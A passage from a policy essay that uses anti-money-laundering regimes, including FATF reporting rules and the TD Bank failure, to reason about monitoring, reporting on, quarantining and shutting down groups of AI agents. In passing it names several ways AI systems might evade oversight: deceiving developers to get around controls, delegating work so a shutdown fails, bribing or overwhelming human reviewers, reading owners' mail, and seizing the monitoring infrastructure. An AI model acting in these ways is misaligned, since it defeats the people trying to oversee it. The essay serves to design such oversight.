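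Bollinger and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for cloud companies and other providers to share data with independent monitors. The banks' experience suggests starting with something like COSMIC, in which companies share information only about agents that have already raised suspicion. This would protect most users' privacy, and it could work because, by the arithmetic above, large developers would encounter at least one member of most of the dangerous groups. If one developer noticed an agent collecting parts of an attack tool, it could ask the others about the accounts that supplied the parts.

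Such an exchange would still miss a group whose members all look harmless to the companies that serve them. To find it, somebody would have to search everyone's records without prior suspicion, as TMNL set out to do. The objections to such a search would be at least as serious for agents' messages as for bank payments, because the messages can reveal far more about the agents' owners. For now, an overseer can realistically hope to see enough of the network inside one organisation or on a well-run platform, but not across the open internet.

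## Duties to report, powers to act and the regulatory record

An organisation that notices a dangerous group may not report it. Premise 6 of the feasibility claim is that whoever finds the pattern has reason to report it, and that someone can act on the report. A bank has little reason of its own to report a customer, because it earns money from the account and the victims of the crime are mostly strangers. Governments have therefore had to use the law to give banks a reason to report.

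### What makes a bank report

The international standard is FATF (2012), the current version of the Financial Action Task Force's Recommendations, with later amendments. It tells countries to make reporting a legal duty, protect those who report, forbid them to warn the customer, set up a national unit to receive the reports, and punish institutions that don't comply.

The US version of the duty is in eCFR's *Reports Required To Be Made By Banks*, part of the online edition of federal regulations. A bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

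- The money comes from crime, or the transaction is meant to hide that it does.
- The customer is trying to evade the reporting rules.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

The words "has reason to suspect" mean that a bank can't avoid the duty by ignoring evidence it already has. It normally has 30 days to file, or 60 if it needs time to identify a suspect. If the laundering is still going on, the bank must also telephone the authorities immediately.

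A customer could sue a bank for revealing confidential information, so FATF wants the law to protect anyone who reports in good faith, even if no crime took place. The secrecy rule keeps suspects from learning that a bank has reported them and moving their money. In the United States, a bank must refuse to hand over a report even under subpoena.

The national unit should be able to ask banks for more information and consult police and government records, so it can combine a report with facts the bank did not have. Penalties should apply to directors and senior managers as well as the institution. FATF also expects authorities to tell banks how to improve their reporting, but Redhead found that banks hear little about whether their reports were useful.

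### Monitoring that existed on paper

TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, was subject to all these rules. In October 2024, it became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiring to launder money. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), which reproduces the Justice Department's announcement, parts of the bank's compliance programme "appeared adequate on paper", but its automated monitoring left out 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024.

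FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) explains why the gap lasted so long. The software lacked the codes it needed to monitor 98% of payments on the domestic network that carries wages and bills. Employees noticed the problem in 2012 and proposed a fix, which a senior manager rejected. An internal review in 2017 recorded that TD Bank didn't monitor these payments. Later reviews wrongly recorded that it did, because nobody had tested which payments reached the software. Managers worked under a "flat cost paradigm", and the officer in charge of compliance listed keeping to it as an accomplishment. The bank admitted the facts in its guilty plea but neither admitted nor denied the rest of FinCEN's account.

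Some of the laundering was obvious without any software. In 2020, a company that claimed to be in the clothing business moved between $8 million and $20 million in cash each quarter, even during the pandemic. An analyst highlighted the company in a monthly report on the bank's largest cash customers. The compliance officer's only comment on the report in this period was a request to receive it quarterly instead of monthly.

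The usual measures of a monitor's performance would not reveal a gap like this. If TD Bank's software had caught 80% of the laundering in the 8% of volume it examined, and laundering was spread evenly across all volume, it would have caught only 6.4% of the total. The share of its alerts that led to reports could still have looked normal. An auditor could have found the gap by comparing the bank's total payments with the total that reached the software. Anyone who monitors AI agents should make the same comparison with their logs before choosing a detection method.

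The Justice Department imposed $1.89 billion in fines and forfeiture on TD Bank, and FinCEN assessed a record $1.3 billion and appointed a monitor for four years. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks Announcing TD Bank's Guilty Plea*, Monaco explained that the law allows a fine of up to $500,000 for each day a bank lacks a working programme, and that prosecutors had never before sought the maximum. The maximum for the period from the start of 2014 to the end of October 2023 is about $1.8 billion. A 20% reduction for partial cooperation and repairs gives a figure close to the actual fine of $1.43 billion.

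These are large sums, but the criminal penalty was only about ten months of the bank's 2023 net income, for nearly ten years of failure. Regulators and the bank's own auditors had repeatedly raised concerns during those years. A manager with a budget to meet this year may not care much about a fine that might arrive in ten years. A penalty that slow would be almost useless for AI agents, whose abilities change within months.

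### Whether the regime reduces crime

TD Bank might be an unusually bad case, so evidence about the whole system matters more. Critics often point out that authorities recover less than 1% of criminal proceeds. Redhead takes this figure from a 2011 United Nations report, and *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) cites a similar estimate from 2020.

Any estimate of the share of laundered money that authorities recover divides a poorly recorded amount by a guess. Redhead's range for laundered money is $800 billion to $2 trillion, so if authorities recovered $8 billion a year (an invented figure), the share would be between 0.4% and 1%. The true share could be several times higher and still be small, so it is fairly safe to say that authorities recover little. But this doesn't show that the rules fail to prevent crime. If someone decides against a fraud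 because the money would be hard to use, there are no proceeds to recover. The share recovered also depends on police and courts, which may not act on a good report.

Comparisons of recoveries with compliance costs are also rough. Axelsen and colleagues put worldwide spending on financial crime compliance at over $200 billion in 2023 and illicit flows at $3.1 trillion. If authorities recovered 1% of those flows, institutions spent more than six times the amount recovered. But the spending figure also covers fraud, corruption and other financial crime, and one of its sources is LexisNexis, which sells compliance services.

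*How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), the most thorough recent review of the evidence, finds no evidence that laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. Effective controls should raise the price of laundering, because launderers would charge more for their risk and trouble, but Axelsen and colleagues cite a press estimate that criminals lose only about 3% to laundering. Nazzari and Reuter blame rich countries that promoted the system but didn't adopt important parts of it, banks that repeatedly broke the rules, and regulators who supervised those banks poorly.

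The review does find evidence that the system helps the authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), on the Global Anticorruption Blog, gives the review's answer to that question as "Not really", which seems fair for prevention but too harsh for enforcement. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, from the British security think tank RUSI, also relies on the review for its claim that decades of effort have had little measurable effect.

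Nearly every country has anti-money-laundering laws, which leaves hardly anywhere to compare them with, so defenders can fairly reply that a lack of evidence for deterrence does not show that there is none. Criminals would presumably find it easier to use their money if banks did not ask where it came from. But this argument would support almost any controls, however expensive, and does not show that the current ones are worth their cost.

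The case for reports as intelligence is stronger, because investigators are known to use the archive. But a drug gang launders money every month, so an investigator who misses it this year may catch it next year, whereas a group of AI agents with a dangerous capability may need to succeed only once.

### From counting reports to judging their usefulness

The Wolfsberg Group wants regulators to judge banks by how useful their information is to the authorities, rather than by how many warning signs they cover or how many alerts and reports they produce. The Group would let banks stop searches that rarely find anything and put the effort into known risks. Where authorities give no feedback, it suggests judging a report by signs such as how complex the investigation was or whether it identified a network.

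The goal is sensible, although banks would also save money. The substitute measures are weaker, because a bank can write a long report about a complicated network that interests nobody. Letting banks decide which searches to drop is also dangerous. When a regulator asked TD Bank about the payments it didn't monitor, the bank replied that it had historically classed them as low-risk, but it later could not find any document to support this.

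US regulators are moving in the Wolfsberg Group's direction. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed what it called a fundamental reform of banks' programmes. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) describes a shift from checking procedures to measuring effectiveness, though the basic structure of the programmes would remain. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, and its proposal would require banking regulators to consult it before taking significant action against a bank. The Federal Reserve made a matching proposal in July. It would concentrate on "significant or systemic" failures (Morrison Foerster, *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026), which would clearly include TD Bank's.

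FinCEN's April proposal was not yet final in September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on preparing for it. Other changes reduce what banks and companies must reveal about ownership. In August, FinCEN made permanent its 2025 decision to stop collecting ownership reports from US companies. In November, it proposed to write into its rules an exemption that spares banks from rechecking a company's owners whenever the company opens another account, as Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026) reports.

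Effectiveness can't be measured unless somebody records what happens to the reports. FATF tells countries to keep statistics on reports, investigations, convictions and seizures. US agencies lack such figures and have no overall joint goal, according to a government audit summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026). Appel (2026) reported in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals* that FATF and two other international bodies had found the United States to be falling short.

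The European Union is centralising instead. Its new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt began work in 2025, a single rulebook will apply in all member states from July 2027, and the authority will start directly supervising some of the riskiest institutions in 2028. It is too early to say whether either approach will reduce crime. The easiest lesson to apply to AI agents is to record from the start what each report led to, because this is very hard to reconstruct after twenty years of filing.

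### Reporting a group that has broken no law

A bank reports because it suspects a crime, but a capable cluster of agents may not have broken any law. Its members may belong to law-abiding firms that don't know what their agents could do together.

A duty to report is still possible. Laws already require laboratories to register certain dangerous pathogens, whether or not anyone intends harm. The third ground in the US banking rule is also a useful model, because it covers unusual, unexplained transactions even if the bank doesn't suspect a particular crime. A similar rule could require a platform to report a group of agents if it has evidence that the group can do a task on the dangerous list, and if it can find no reasonable explanation or adequate safeguards.

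The security company whose agents test clients' networks would then have an explanation. To avoid repeated reports about it, the overseer could let the company register its agents under rules like those for cash reports by US banks. Banks can exempt some established businesses from these reports if they review most of the exemptions every year, but they must still report anything suspicious that an exempt customer does.

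The practice of keeping reports secret from the customer transfers less well to AI agents. A launderer who hears about a report will move the money, but the owner of a dangerous group of agents may be the person best able to stop it. An overseer should therefore usually warn the owner, unless it has reason to suspect the owner too. It should send the warning where the agents can't read it, since many agents have access to their owners' email.

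Protection from liability would matter at least as much to model developers as it does to banks. A developer that reports a customer's agents may have to reveal confidential code or messages, and may turn out to be wrong. Without protection, its lawyers would probably advise it to say nothing. But a heavy penalty for failing to report could lead developers to report too much, as in the crying-wolf model.

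### What AI companies must report now

A few laws already require AI developers to report incidents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

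California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the incidents the act lists involve actual injury or damage, but the list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

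The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An outside auditor could check whether a company's monitoring covers the activity it is supposed to cover, which nobody did at TD Bank.

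None of these arrangements appears to cover a group of agents run by different parties. Suppose a planning agent uses one developer's model, a programming agent uses another's, and a third agent runs an open-weight model on its owner's machine. Together they could break into hospital networks, but they haven't tried, so there is no incident to report. Neither developer's model has the capability by itself. If the group later attacked a hospital, the two developers might each have to report their own model's part. The third agent's owner is not a frontier developer and would probably have no duty under these laws.

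The present rules are better suited to groups of agents inside one company. California's risk summaries could describe what a developer's own agents can do together, although the law doesn't specifically require this. The rules therefore come closest to covering the groups that an overseer can already see best, and are weakest where the evidence is divided among companies.

### Who could receive the reports

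A body that receives reports about AI agents would need more technical skill than a financial intelligence unit, because it would have to test what a group of agents can do. An organisation like the UK AI Security Institute has experience of testing models. The body would also need the legal power to demand records from several companies. That power lets a financial intelligence unit connect the two halves of a scheme split between two banks.

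Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with the authority to investigate and intervene. They also discuss "regulatory markets", in which the government sets the goals and licensed auditors and insurers compete to check that companies meet them. Competition might bring in expertise that governments lack, but a company could choose the auditor least likely to find problems.

Insurers have a better reason to check agents carefully, since they pay for the damage. They could charge more for agents with poor controls, or refuse to cover them. But an insurer with $500 million to lose has little more reason to worry about a $10 billion disaster than a $500 million one, because it would go bankrupt after paying 5% of the larger cost. Insurance may therefore work better for ordinary failures than for the harms that motivate this kind of monitoring.

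Somebody also has to be legally responsible for a group of agents. Tomašev and colleagues point to company law, which can hold a firm liable as a single body without tracing every decision to an employee. This would work for agents owned by one firm. If the agents have different owners, there is no single firm to hold liable, so the law would need to make someone else responsible, perhaps whoever runs the orchestrator, though that would not cover groups without one.

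### Slowing, isolating and stopping a group

Tomašev and colleagues propose responses of increasing severity, some of which would start automatically.

| Response | What happens | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the group down | The market raises the cost of each transaction or limits how often agents can use a service | A dangerous task may need only a few actions |
| Remove risky tools | Agents lose access to functions such as modifying themselves | Honest specialists may need the same tools |
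| Quarantine | The market isolates the agents and limits their resources | Members outside the market are unaffected |
| Pause the market | All non-essential activity stops | Every harmless user pays for the pause |

Slowing a group down gives reviewers time without ending the group's work. Suppose an attack takes a million messages and the group sends 100,000 an hour. The attack would finish in 10 hours, before reviewers could complete a 40-hour review. With a limit of 5,000 messages an hour, it would take more than eight days. But the limit helps only if the overseer notices the group early, and it would hardly delay an attacker that needs just one stolen password.

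Stopping a group completely is hard because an agent may have started other processes or handed work to agents elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want systems that track everything an agent has delegated, and a safe way to resume work if the alarm was false. Outside a controlled market, the overseer would also need help from each company that hosts a member. If three companies host the group and each independently has an 80% chance of acting within the hour, the chance that all three do so is 51%.

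Financial law offers a model for temporary restrictions. Under the new EU rulebook, a bank must hold a suspicious transaction while it files a report. If the authorities give no instruction within three working days, the bank may go ahead after considering the risk. The deadline protects customers from an indefinite freeze and makes the authorities decide quickly. An overseer could set a similar time limit on a quarantine, but lifting all restrictions when it expires might be too risky. The quarantine could instead be reduced to a speed limit unless the overseer gives a reason to keep it.

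### Capture and misuse

A body that can see what agents do and stop them would be an attractive target for corruption. Tomašev and colleagues worry that powerful people, or a patchwork AGI itself, could take control of the central infrastructure and then disable the safeguards or use them as a weapon.

Bribing bank employees can cost launderers very little. One laundering network moved more than $470 million through TD Bank and gave the bank's employees gift cards worth just over $57,000, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 laundered. In another scheme, five employees helped launderers by issuing them dozens of cash-machine cards. AI agents could try to bribe human reviewers in the same way, or could persuade or overwhelm them instead.

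The monitor's rightful owners could also misuse it. A platform could flag a competitor's agents and read their work, or a government could use the system to watch journalists. *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (Pavlidis, Chatzichristofis and Gavriil, 2026) explains that suspicion is convenient for such misuse because it lets authorities and banks act without proof, while secrecy rules stop the person affected from learning the grounds. Pavlidis and colleagues argue that AI makes suspicion even harder to contest, because the suspicion may come from a pattern across many records and countries instead of any particular act. Suspicion of a capability would be harder still to answer, since the agents' owner would have to show what they cannot do as a group.

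Dividing the power among several bodies would help. Suppose a long shutdown needs the agreement of two out of three overseers, and each has a 5% chance of being corrupt. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about 0.7%. A single corrupt overseer could not shut down a rival or protect a dangerous group. The benefit would be much smaller if the same government appointed all three overseers, or if they all used the same AI model to review evidence. Each additional overseer with access to the agents' messages also increases the risk of a leak, so it would be safer to let most overseers see only the cases they have to vote on.
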